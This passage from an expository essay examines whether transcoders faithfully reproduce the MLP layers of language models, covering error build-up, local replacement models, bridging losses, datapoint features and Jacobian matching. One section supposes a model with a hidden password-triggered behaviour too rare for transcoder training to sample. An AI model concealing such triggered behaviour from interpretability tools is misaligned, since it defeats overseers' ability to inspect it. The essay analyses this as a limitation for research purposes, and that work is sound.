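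The second case was a one-layer network that adds two numbers modulo 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already explained how it works. The network turns the numbers into sines and cosines, combines them with trigonometric identities, and picks the answer at which the resulting waves line up. Their evidence included something like tests of the two component axioms, but nothing like tests of the prefix axioms. Palumbo and colleagues ran the missing tests and found a perfect match on the test inputs.

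That result depends on a loose definition of "match". For the middle step, Palumbo and colleagues treated two states as the same if exchanging them would make no difference to anything later. When they rounded the values to one decimal place and compared those, the states disagreed on every input. There is a precedent for the looser definition in CompCert, where the relation between states ignores registers that the program will never read again. But CompCert's proof is about behaviour. If we define equal states by their effect on the output, checking the states tells us little that checking the output wouldn't, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that such definitions limit how well the equivalence axioms can test a network's internal behaviour.

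### Letting the replacement run by itself

For real replacement models, the closest equivalent to a prefix test is to swap in all the transcoders at once and check the output. In this test, the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction on only half of the test prompts, which could not have been predicted from its reconstruction error of about 11.5%. That figure can't be used in the bound above either, because it measures error in the MLP outputs, not distances in the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues call this a hard evaluation because one error anywhere can badly degrade the result. Attention makes the problem worse because the attention layers still run normally on the drifted states, so they may collect information from different tokens than before.

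In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured how the damage depends on which layers they replace. They used CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written category names. Its image encoder is a 12-layer transformer whose tokens are patches of the image, plus one token that summarises the whole image. Their CLTs accounted for about 91% of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 categories, accuracy changed as follows.

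| Layers with CLT in place of MLP | CLT on all tokens | CLT on summary token only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65% | 61.65% |
| Last 2 | 61.20% | 61.39% |
| Last 5 | 62.08% | 61.86% |
| Last 9 | 54.84% | 61.69% |
| All 12 | 51.12% | 61.74% |

In the first column of results, longer chains of substitutes do more harm, apparently because errors build up as the recurrence describes. But in the last column, twelve substitutions in a row do no harm when they affect only the summary token, perhaps because at every layer that token can draw fresh information from image patches that still pass through the original MLP layers. The number of substituted layers therefore matters less than whether correct information is available to dilute the errors.

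These figures also make the replacement look better than a prefix test would. They measure how often the model picks the right category, not how often it agrees with the original, and two models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. With the CLT in the last five layers, accuracy rose slightly, so the replacement must have disagreed with the original on some images.

The highest agreement figures are harder to interpret. Besides the 98.7% already mentioned for its smallest model, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports 97.3% to 98.7% for three larger Qwen-3 models, on 50 prompts for each of three tasks. However, its circuits come from a version of the replacement model that includes a correction for each prompt, and the paper doesn't specify whether the agreement test left the correction out. If the test included it, near-perfect agreement would be automatic.

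### A version that is exact by construction

Most researchers study that corrected version. Ameisen and colleagues call it the local replacement model because they build a new one for every prompt. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method to image generators and clearly describes its three ingredients.

The first is a set of error terms. On the chosen prompt, researchers run the original model, record the vector $x_\ell$ entering each MLP layer, and store the transcoder's mistake,

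$$e_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell) - \mathrm{TC}_\ell(x_\ell).$$

The local model then replaces the MLP layer with $\mathrm{TC}_\ell(x) + e_\ell$. At $x = x_\ell$, the transcoder's output cancels, leaving $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell)$. The first layer's output is therefore correct, so the second layer receives the correct input, and by induction there is no gap at any layer.

The second ingredient is frozen attention, which means the local model reuses the original's attention weights for this prompt instead of recomputing them. These weights set how strongly each token draws on each other token. The third ingredient is freezing the numbers the model divides its vectors by when it rescales them. With both frozen, everything between one feature and the next is linear, so researchers can write the input to any feature as an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens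 and the error terms.

This exactness is useful for bookkeeping but doesn't measure the quality of the transcoders. An untrained transcoder would also give an exact match, because large error terms would make up the difference. So would a transcoder whose features never became active, though the error terms would then be the whole explanation.

The correction guarantees a match only on the prompt where the error was measured. Suppose the real layer returns $x^2$ and the transcoder returns $3x$. On a prompt where $x = 2$, the layer gives 4 and the transcoder gives 6, so the error term is −2 and the corrected transcoder computes $3x - 2$. This matches the layer at $x = 2$, but at $x = 3$ it gives 7 where the layer gives 9. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and departs from it further away. The comparison slightly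 overstates the match, because a first-order Taylor approximation would also have the right slope, whereas the transcoder's slope at $x = 2$ is 3 and the layer's is 4. Consistent with this, when they disturbed the local model and the original in the same way, the two responses drifted apart over the following layers.

The error terms show how much the features fail to explain. For the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", which the original model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt's tokens using a CLT, and 37% using per-layer transcoders. The rest began at error terms, which have no inputs to trace. In the part of their model that handles images, Mazur and colleagues found that 46% of the input to a typical feature came from other features and 30% from error terms, although the 30% includes connections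 they dropped to save computing time. In the part that handles text, features supplied 84%.

The match can be much worse on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't tell what had prompted the refusal.

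Freezing attention omits part of the computation without leaving an error term to record the omission. For example, the model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The local model correctly attributes this answer to the earlier word "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is that it had followed "Aunt" before. That step is in the computation of the attention weights, which the local model takes as given, so it is missing even though the local model's output is exact.

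### Training the replacement on its own states

If the trouble is that transcoders never meet their predecessors' errors during training, an obvious remedy is to train them together while the replacement model runs by itself. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, did this for a narrower task. They wanted to know how further training had turned a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, into one that reasons at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their replacement keeps the older model's MLP layers and adds a transcoder at each layer to imitate only the difference:

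$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{old}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{new}}(x).$$

Everything else comes from the newer model, which serves as the original here. One training term penalises differences between the two models' final predictions. Another penalises the squared distance between $\hat h_\ell$ and $h_\ell$ at every layer, relative to the size of $h_\ell$. Because $\hat h_\ell$ is now the replacement's own state, this second term measures prefix equivalence, whereas ordinary transcoder training measures component equivalence.

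Hu and colleagues also added what they call a bridging loss, which starts a run in one model and finishes it in the other. Let $y$ be the original's predicted probabilities for the next token, and let KL stand for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The two parts are

$$\sum_\ell \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\ (f_n \circ \dots \circ f_\ell)(\hat h_\ell)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_\ell \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\ (g_n \circ \dots \circ g_\ell)(h_\ell)\big).$$

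The first passes the replacement's state to the original's remaining layers, so it is a graded version of prefix replaceability. The second passes the original's state to the replacement's remaining layers. This model has 28 layers, so there are $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) ways to mix real and substitute layers. The bridging loss covers the mixtures that switch from one to the other exactly once.

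With all 28 layers replaced, the top prediction matched the original's on 86.4% of tokens when an average of only 0.1 features were active per layer, and on 90.8% when 10 were. This is much higher than the 50% for the 18-layer CLT, but the task is easier because the transcoders model only a difference between two related models and the test included the many tokens that are easy to predict. Even without transcoders, combining the old model's MLP layers with the rest of the new model gave a match on 71.5% of tokens.

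When Hu and colleagues trained the replacement without the bridging loss, its states stayed close to the original's at every layer, as measured by squared distance. But the two models' states were not interchangeable. When only some of the layers were replaced (the first few, the last few or just one), the predictions moved substantially further from the original's than they did with the bridging loss.

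A small squared error can still change the answer, because squared distance weights all directions equally and later layers don't. Suppose the state has two coordinates, (10, 0.1), and a later layer of the original decides between two answers by the sign of the second. A replacement with the state (10, −0.1) has a relative squared error of only 0.0004, but the original's later layer would give the opposite answer if it received that state. The replacement's own later layers may still give the right answer if they learned alongside its earlier layers to map each sign to the opposite answer.

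In ordinary per-layer training, one transcoder can't learn to compensate for another, because each learns from the original's states and never sees another's output. Joint training helps the replacement cope with its own errors, but a later layer can learn to correct an earlier one, and the replacement's steps then no longer match the original's one by one. The bridging loss discourages this by making each model's layers work with the other's states. When Hu and colleagues used it, predictions improved steadily as they put more of the original's layers back, which suggests that each transcoder was imitating its own layer.

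## Agreement only on the training data, and matching derivatives as a remedy

Besides letting error build up, layer-by-layer training compares each layer with its substitute only on states that occur when the model processes the training text. Even a transcoder with zero training error might therefore behave differently from its layer on other states.

Simulation proofs don't have this gap. Leroy's square must hold for every pair of related states, including every state the programs can reach. Leroy can prove this because he treats the values in the registers as unknowns. His proof that an addition instruction preserves the relation covers any two numbers, so unusual numbers need no separate check.

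Training works from examples instead. Leaving aside the sparsity penalty, it minimises an average over a distribution $D$ of states,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2,$$

and an average counts each state in proportion to how often it turns up.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Suppose a model has a hidden behaviour, such as a special response to a password, that appears once in every billion tokens. A training set of 100 million tokens would contain, on average,

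$$10^{8}\times 10^{-9} = 0.1$$

examples of it. If the occurrences are independent, there is about a 90% chance that the set contains none at all. The training loss would then be exactly the same whatever the layer did on receiving the password.

A set of 100 million tokens is realistic. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used that many to train transcoders for GPT-2. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used more, training transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B with four passes through 10 billion tokens. That larger set would contain about ten examples of the password, and the repeated passes would add no new ones.

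Even ten examples may be too few. If the transcoder's error on those tokens were 100 times higher than usual, its average error would rise by only about one part in ten million. The transcoder also has a limited number of features, and training will tend to use them for common text, where they reduce the loss most. According to a comment on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post about sparse autoencoders, Anthropic has suggested that about a billion features are needed to capture one that occurs once in a billion tokens. The Qwen-3 transcoders mentioned earlier have 163,840 each.

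### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers had seen simplified models go wrong on unfamiliar inputs before transcoders became popular. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket still open. They then simplified the second attention layer by taking the vectors that determine which token attends to which and keeping only the directions in which these vectors varied most across 1,000 training sequences.

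With only four directions left, the simplified model still made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Anyone studying the simplified model would therefore have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

Friedman and colleagues found the opposite mistake with a different simplification, in which each token attends only to its highest-scoring match instead of spreading its attention over several tokens. The simplified model agreed with the original on new patterns but slightly outperformed it on brackets nested more deeply than any in the training set.

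They also tested models that predict the next character of Java code. When the next character belonged to a name that had appeared earlier, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in programming languages absent from the training data. Deeper nesting in Java made no discernible difference, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

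One likely explanation is that these methods keep whatever varies most in the training data, while the original relies on weaker signals for harder cases. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) includes a small demonstration with a network that had learned to recognise an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two strongest directions of its internal vectors, the network still recognised the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. None of these experiments used transcoders, but squared reconstruction error has the same bias because omitting a signal with little variance adds little to the loss.

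### The absolute-value experiment

The absolute-value experiment by Olah shows a transcoder going wrong in a case where we know exactly what the layer does. The layer returns the absolute value of each coordinate, using two neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

One neuron handles positive inputs and the other negative inputs, and neither reads any other coordinate.

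Olah first trained a transcoder on random vectors. Each coordinate was either zero or, with a fixed probability, a number drawn evenly from between −1 and 1. The transcoder recovered the layer's own neurons almost exactly. He then added one special input,

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots),$$

and repeated it so that it made up a fixed share of the training data. With a share of 5%, the transcoder learned a new feature of the form

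$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\kappa\, p\cdot x - b),$$

where $\kappa$ and $b$ are positive numbers. This feature is active only on inputs that resemble $p$, and what it writes is $p$ itself. The transcoder still had features for the first three coordinates, but they had rotated so that they were no longer active on $p$.

Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The absolute-value layer treats $p$ like any other input, so only the transcoder has memorised it. The feature would be correct if the layer had memorised $p$ too, as language models probably do with some passages that are repeated in their training data.

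To detect such features automatically, Olah looked at the vector $u$ that each feature writes when the input is $p$, and computed

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(u\cdot \hat p - \max_{j\le 3} u_j\big),$$

where $\hat p$ is $p$ scaled to length 1. An honest feature for the first coordinate writes $(1,0,0,\dots)$, which gives $0.58 - 1$ inside the ReLU and so a score of zero. A feature that writes all of $p$ scores $1.73 - 1 = 0.73$. Olah describes the measure as crude but useful as a starting point.

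Datapoint features need both a repeated input and pressure towards sparsity, and Olah found that their appearance depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of that pressure. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose training adds a penalty of $\lambda$ to the loss for each active feature. On $p$, the layer's own method needs three active features, one for each nonzero coordinate, while memorising needs only the datapoint feature. If $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, memorising it lowers the average penalty by $2\lambda r$, but the new feature causes some error on other inputs that resemble $p$. If this error adds a roughly fixed amount to the loss, memorising lowers the total loss once $\lambda r$ is large enough, and doubling the repetition has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

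A simplified case shows how much the mechanism can differ even when the output at $p$ is exactly right. It uses only the first three coordinates, so $p = (1,1,1)$, and the whole transcoder is the single feature $p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p\cdot x - 2)$.

| Input | True output | Memorising feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
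| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the second row the coordinates add up to 2.5, so the feature's activation is 0.5 and it writes 0.5 in all three places, which means that lowering one input has lowered every output. Olah's transcoder would have had smaller errors, because its other features also respond to inputs like these, but the feature it used on $p$ had the same fault.

### Matching derivatives

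Comparing outputs at $p$ can't reveal this fault, but comparing derivatives at $p$ can. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. At $p$, the Jacobians of the true layer and the memorising feature are

$$J_{\text{true}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{mem}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

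In the true layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the memorising version, each output depends equally on all three.

Olah therefore suggested adding a penalty on the difference to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2,$$

where the subscript $F$ (for Frobenius) means that we square every entry of the matrix and add up the results. In the example, the penalty is 6, one for each off-diagonal entry.

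He also gives a more general reason to look at Jacobians. The obvious way to compare two mechanisms is to compare their weights, but many sets of weights describe the same layer. We can renumber the neurons, or double the numbers going into a ReLU neuron and halve what it writes, without changing anything that matters. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer ignores such differences. It is a sum with one term for each active neuron,

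$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active at}\ x} w^{\text{out}}_i \,(w^{\text{in}}_i)^{\top},$$

where $w^{\text{in}}_i$ is the direction the neuron reads and $w^{\text{out}}_i$ the direction it writes. As $x$ varies, the sum also carries information about which neurons are active together.

Computing whole Jacobians during training would be very expensive. If the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, the matrix has almost 17 million entries for every token. But there is a cheap way to estimate the penalty. Write $A$ for the difference between the two Jacobians, and let $v$ be a random vector whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

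$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|Av\|_2^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\big[v^{\top}A^{\top}Av\big] = \mathrm{tr}(A^{\top}A) = \|A\|_F^2.$$

The product $Av$ measures how differently the two layers respond to a small change in their input along $v$, and standard software can compute it without building the matrix $A$.

We can check the estimate on the example by letting each coordinate of $v$ be 1 or −1. For $v = (1,1,1)$, the true layer's response is $(1,1,1)$ and the memorising feature's is $(3,3,3)$, so the squared distance between them is 12. For $v = (1,1,-1)$, the responses are $(1,1,-1)$ and $(1,1,1)$, and the squared distance is 4. Of the eight possible vectors, two give 12 and six give 4, so the average is 6, which equals the exact penalty.

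When Olah added this penalty in the toy problem, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the three coordinates of $p$ remained slightly rotated.

### How much coverage derivatives add

Training on derivatives is older than transcoders. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) proposed it for cases where the correct derivatives are available, such as training one network to imitate another. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, then showed that matching Jacobians is equivalent to matching outputs on inputs with a little noise added. Let $d$ be the difference between the two functions' outputs at $x$, and suppose both functions are linear near $x$, as ReLU layers are almost everywhere. If the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate and stays within the linear region, the average squared difference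 on the noisy inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\,\|d + A\varepsilon\|_2^2 = \|d\|_2^2 + \sigma^2\|A\|_F^2.$$

A derivative penalty therefore acts like extra training examples close to the existing ones. It checks agreement in a small neighbourhood around each example, not only at the example itself.

The neighbourhoods can still leave large areas uncovered. Suppose a layer returns its input $x$, and we train a replacement on $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The replacement could return

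$$x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.4) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.6).$$

The last three terms produce a small bump between 0.4 and 0.6 and cancel everywhere else, so both the outputs and the slopes are correct at the two training points. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) shows more generally that a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network can learn any chosen outputs and directional derivatives at its training inputs, provided the inputs are far enough apart. Matching both is therefore not enough to determine what the network does elsewhere. A sparsity penalty may discourage needless bumps, but it helped cause the problem in Olah's experiment.

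Matching derivatives therefore does little to solve the problem in the password example. If the training text contains nothing near the state that the password produces, derivatives at other states are unlikely to reveal the special response.

Random directions also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) points out that real data often occupies only a small part of the space, so most random steps lead away from it. If states vary in only 100 of 4,096 independent directions, a random vector has on average 2.4% of its squared length in those 100. The paper instead chooses directions using the Jacobian of the network being imitated. But directions in which real data doesn't vary may also matter to a researcher who plans to intervene on a model's internal states.

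Results from other uses of derivative matching don't show how much it would help here. Experiments have often been encouraging, but *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) noted that theory had not yet established which prediction problems, if any, certainly benefit.

### Ways to match the wrong thing

Olah worries that a transcoder could learn to satisfy the penalty without adopting the layer's mechanism. It could use features with large weights and very negative biases, which barely activate but have steep slopes. For example, at $x = 1$ the feature

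$$0.01\,\mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$$

adds only 0.0001 to the output but a full 1 to the slope. A transcoder whose slope was too low by 1 could use it to correct the Jacobian almost for free, since a penalty on total activity hardly registers such a weak activation. The correction would vanish as soon as $x$ fell below 0.9999. Researchers who study adversarial attacks on neural networks know a similar trick as gradient masking. Olah found that a tanh penalty like the one used for CLTs, which roughly counts active features, helps significantly. He also suggests penalising each feature's own contribution to the Jacobian, which is cheap to compute from the lengths of its encoder and decoder directions.

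His other reservation is that a perfect match might be undesirable. If the original model spreads each concept over many neurons, and each of those neurons also helps to represent other concepts, the Jacobian will contain side effects as well as the intended computation. If one active concept is spread over ten neurons, Olah would expect the Jacobian to have one strong direction of response, for that concept, and nine weak ones, for the other things those neurons help to represent. A readable replacement should reproduce the strong direction and leave out the weak ones. But the penalty adds up all the differences, so a low but nonzero value doesn't show whether the transcoder has dropped harmless side effects or part of the real computation.

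An ordinary transcoder couldn't match the Jacobian perfectly anyway. Each active feature contributes a single term to the sum above, so a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while an MLP layer may respond to thousands. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues try to overcome this limit by replacing features with small matrices, each active only on some inputs, because a single matrix can respond to changes in many directions. They trained these replacements only to reproduce the layer's output, but the replacements' Jacobians matched the original's substantially better than the Jacobians of transcoders with the same L0 did.

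### Attempts on language models

Nobody seems to have trained language-model transcoders to match Jacobians yet. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well existing transcoders match their layers' Jacobians and found an alignment of only about 0.3 out of 1 in Gemma 3 4B, but they didn't train transcoders to improve it.

The amount of computation is probably not the main obstacle to matching derivatives. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that uses Jacobians when training on language models, though for a different purpose. It trains one sparse autoencoder on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, and penalises the Jacobian between their features so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. If $k$ features are active on each side, at most $k^2$ entries of that Jacobian can be nonzero, which makes it manageable to compute. According to the *Jacobian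 Sparse Autoencoders* blog post, training such a pair takes about twice as long as training one standard autoencoder. But a sparse Jacobian isn't necessarily correct, and a penalty that favours simple connections could also remove real ones.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes a different approach, dividing a model's own weights into simple pieces instead of training a substitute for each layer. Two of the five terms in its loss are meant to promote mechanistic faithfulness. One uses random sampling, and the other is adversarial, meaning that training searches for conditions under which the reconstruction does badly. A worst-case search is closer in spirit than an average to a proof about every state, but it can still miss failures.

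### Same derivatives, different mechanism

Suppose all these practical problems disappeared, and a transcoder had the same Jacobian as its layer at every point of some region, not just at the training points. If the region is connected, so that a path inside it links any two points $a$ and $b$, we can add up the changes along the path $x(t)$:

$$f(b) - f(a) = \int_0^1 J_f(x(t))\,x'(t)\,dt.$$

The right-hand side is the same for both functions, so both change by the same amount between any two points. They can differ only by a constant, and comparing their outputs at a single point determines what it is. (This requires the functions to be continuous. A JumpReLU feature leaps from zero to its threshold, and the slopes on either side don't record the leap.)

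Conversely, two functions with the same outputs throughout a region have the same derivatives inside it, so if we know all of a layer's outputs, knowing its derivatives adds nothing. Derivatives are useful because real training sets are finite, and each example gives more information when it comes with a Jacobian. But they can't distinguish two mechanisms that compute the same function.

The absolute value again provides an example:

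$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x.$$

The first version is Olah's layer. The second fits the design of a skip transcoder, which adds a linear function of the input to the features' output. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) introduced this design to reduce reconstruction error. Both versions are exact for every $x$, with a slope of −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Yet at $x = -1$, the first has an active neuron that detects negative numbers, while the second has no active feature and its output comes entirely from the linear part. The second would also have a lower sparsity penalty if the penalty counted only active features.

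Whether this matters depends on what people want from an explanation. In the comments on the blog post about cross-layer transcoders, one commenter cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Either version of the absolute value is good enough for that purpose. One of the post's authors replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement. A researcher who reports that a model contains a detector for negative numbers is making the stronger claim, and the two versions would lead to different conclusions about it.

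## Different parts inside a single matched layer

The parts inside a layer could still differ from the original's even if training matched the layer's output perfectly on every possible input, as with the two formulas for the absolute value. How much they can differ depends on the kind of layer and on how much computation happens between one comparison and the next.

### How large a step is

Olah's remark about sorting concerned programs whose memory matches after every computational step. Insertion sort is an example with larger steps. It keeps a sorted section at the front of the list and repeatedly inserts the next number into it. One version finds the right place with a linear scan, comparing the new number with the sorted numbers from right to left until it reaches a smaller one. Another uses binary search. It compares the new number with the middle number of the sorted section (the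 right-hand one if there are two), rules out half of the section, and repeats.

Both versions start here with the list 5, 2, 4, 1, 3.

| Number inserted | List afterwards, in both versions | Linear scan compares it with | Binary search compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 5, 4, 1, 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 5, 1, 3 | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 | 5, 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 2 | 4, 2 |

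Linear scan and binary search produce the same list after every insertion, on this list or any other. Their comparisons first differ here at the fourth, where the linear scan compares 1 with 5 and binary search compares 1 with 4. Inserting a number into a sorted list of 1,000 can take 1,000 comparisons with a linear scan, but takes at most 10 with binary search.

Olah's remark is therefore plausible if "step" means a single comparison, but false if it means a whole insertion. Transcoder training checks the state once per layer, which is like checking the list after each insertion. The training loss does not measure the individual neurons, which correspond to the comparisons.

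His other premise, that a transcoder applies only one nonlinearity per step, rules out calculations with several stages inside a layer, but little else. By the universal approximation theorem, a single layer of nonlinear units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it is wide enough, and transcoders are very wide.

A replacement is only useful if it differs from the original at some level of detail. Requiring every feature to match a neuron would shrink the step and settle what the parts are, but it would also bring back the neurons that researchers wanted to replace because they were hard to read.

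### Two layers with the same function

The second formula for the absolute value, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$, needs a skip connection to supply the $-x$. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, give an example that doesn't. Think of $x$ as the temperature of a fridge and of the output as the volume of an alarm, which is silent between 0 and 1 and gets louder outside that range. Two layers compute this function exactly:

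$$A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad B(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) - 1.$$

| Temperature | Alarm | Neurons in A ("too cold", "too hot") | Neurons in B ("not too cold", "not too hot") |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

Each layer has two neurons, and the labels in the table are fair descriptions of them. At an acceptable temperature, both neurons are inactive in A and active in B.

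The two layers also lead to different circuits. Suppose an earlier feature raises $x$. In A, it pushes "too hot" up and "too cold" down, while in B, it pushes "not too cold" up and "not too hot" down. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that connections computed from a transcoder's weights belong to the transcoder and describe the original only to the extent that the two functions agree. The warning should be stronger, because A and B agree perfectly and their connections still differ.

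Both examples follow from the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a) = a$. If we replace a neuron with its mirror image, which has the same threshold but is active on the other side of it, the output changes only by a linear function of the input. In the absolute value example, that function is $-x$, which the skip connection adds. In the fridge example, we replace both neurons, and their linear functions, $-x$ and $x-1$, add up to the constant $-1$.

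### When a function does fix the weights

ReLU networks usually don't have such ambiguities. The graph of a ReLU layer consists of flat pieces that meet at folds, and each fold lies where some neuron switches on or off. The fold's position determines the direction the neuron reads and its threshold, while the change in slope across the fold determines what the neuron writes. Only the order and scale of the neurons remain undetermined, and those differences are harmless.

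Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, used folds to prove that some deep networks have essentially unique weights. For every design with one output and layers that never get wider from input to output, they construct a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling, among networks of the same design that meet some mild conditions. The proof does not establish that any particular trained network has this property.

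Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned the idea into an algorithm that runs a network on inputs along random lines, finds the points where the slope changes, and works out which fold each point lies on. Without looking inside the networks, they recovered the first layer of small networks two to four layers deep, and most of the second layer in two-layer networks, with very high accuracy. They also found that some networks have extra ambiguities. For instance, if a neuron is inactive whenever a neuron in the next layer is active, slightly changing the weight between them doesn't affect the output.

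A fold doesn't show on which side its neuron is active. In a deep network, the response of later layers can settle this, but a single layer may leave it open, which is the difference between A and B. Stock and Gribonval worked out when that happens. For a network with one hidden layer, like a classic MLP layer, the function on a large enough bounded region determines the weights exactly when two conditions hold. No two neurons may share a boundary (they call such neurons twins), and no group $T$ of neurons may satisfy

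$$\sum_{i\in T} w^{\text{out}}_i\,(w^{\text{in}}_i)^{\top} = 0,$$

where $w^{\text{in}}_i$ and $w^{\text{out}}_i$ are the directions that neuron $i$ reads and writes. When the sum is zero, we can replace the whole group with mirror images and correct the output with a constant. In layer A, the sum over both neurons is $1\times(-1) + 1\times 1 = 0$.

Stock and Gribonval also compare layers of different widths, and here their result supports Olah. Suppose one ReLU layer meets both conditions and another has no twins and no neurons with zero weights. If the two give the same output on every input, they must have the same number of neurons and the same weights, apart from order and scale.

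Once we allow twins, extra width creates new possibilities. For example,

$$|x| = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(5-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-5) - 5$$

holds for every $x$. At $x=-1$ the right-hand side is $0 + 6 - 0 - 5 = 1$, and at $x=7$ it is $14 + 0 - 2 - 5 = 7$. This layer uses three neurons instead of two, needs no skip connection, and has no neuron that is active only on negative numbers. If the input never exceeds 5, the third neuron is never active and we can delete it, which leaves two neurons that have no twins but still differ from the original pair. This is why Stock and Gribonval find that the absolute value determines its two neurons if we know the function on the whole number line, but not if we know it only on a bounded part. MLP layers do receive bounded inputs, because the model rescales the vectors before they enter.

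*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which deeper networks also have unique weights, and confirms that the weights can be unique only if there are no twins. A single answer is unlikely to cover all ReLU networks, because *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) shows that how freely the weights can change without changing the function varies even among networks of the same design.

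### Why the theorems don't cover transcoders

The most important obstacle is that the theorems require exact equality, while transcoders only approximate the original layer's outputs. Showing that layers with nearly equal outputs have nearly equal weights would take a different kind of theorem.

Width is another obstacle, because Phuong and Lampert's theorem requires the two networks to have the same number of neurons in each layer, with no layer wider than the one before. A transcoder has far more features than its input has coordinates, and usually far more than the MLP layer has neurons. Stock and Gribonval allow different widths but not twins, which training doesn't prevent. Many transcoders also use JumpReLU or TopK, which keeps only the $K$ largest activations on each token, instead of a plain ReLU.

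The original layer usually isn't a ReLU layer either. Many current models use gated MLP layers, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the input,

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x).$$

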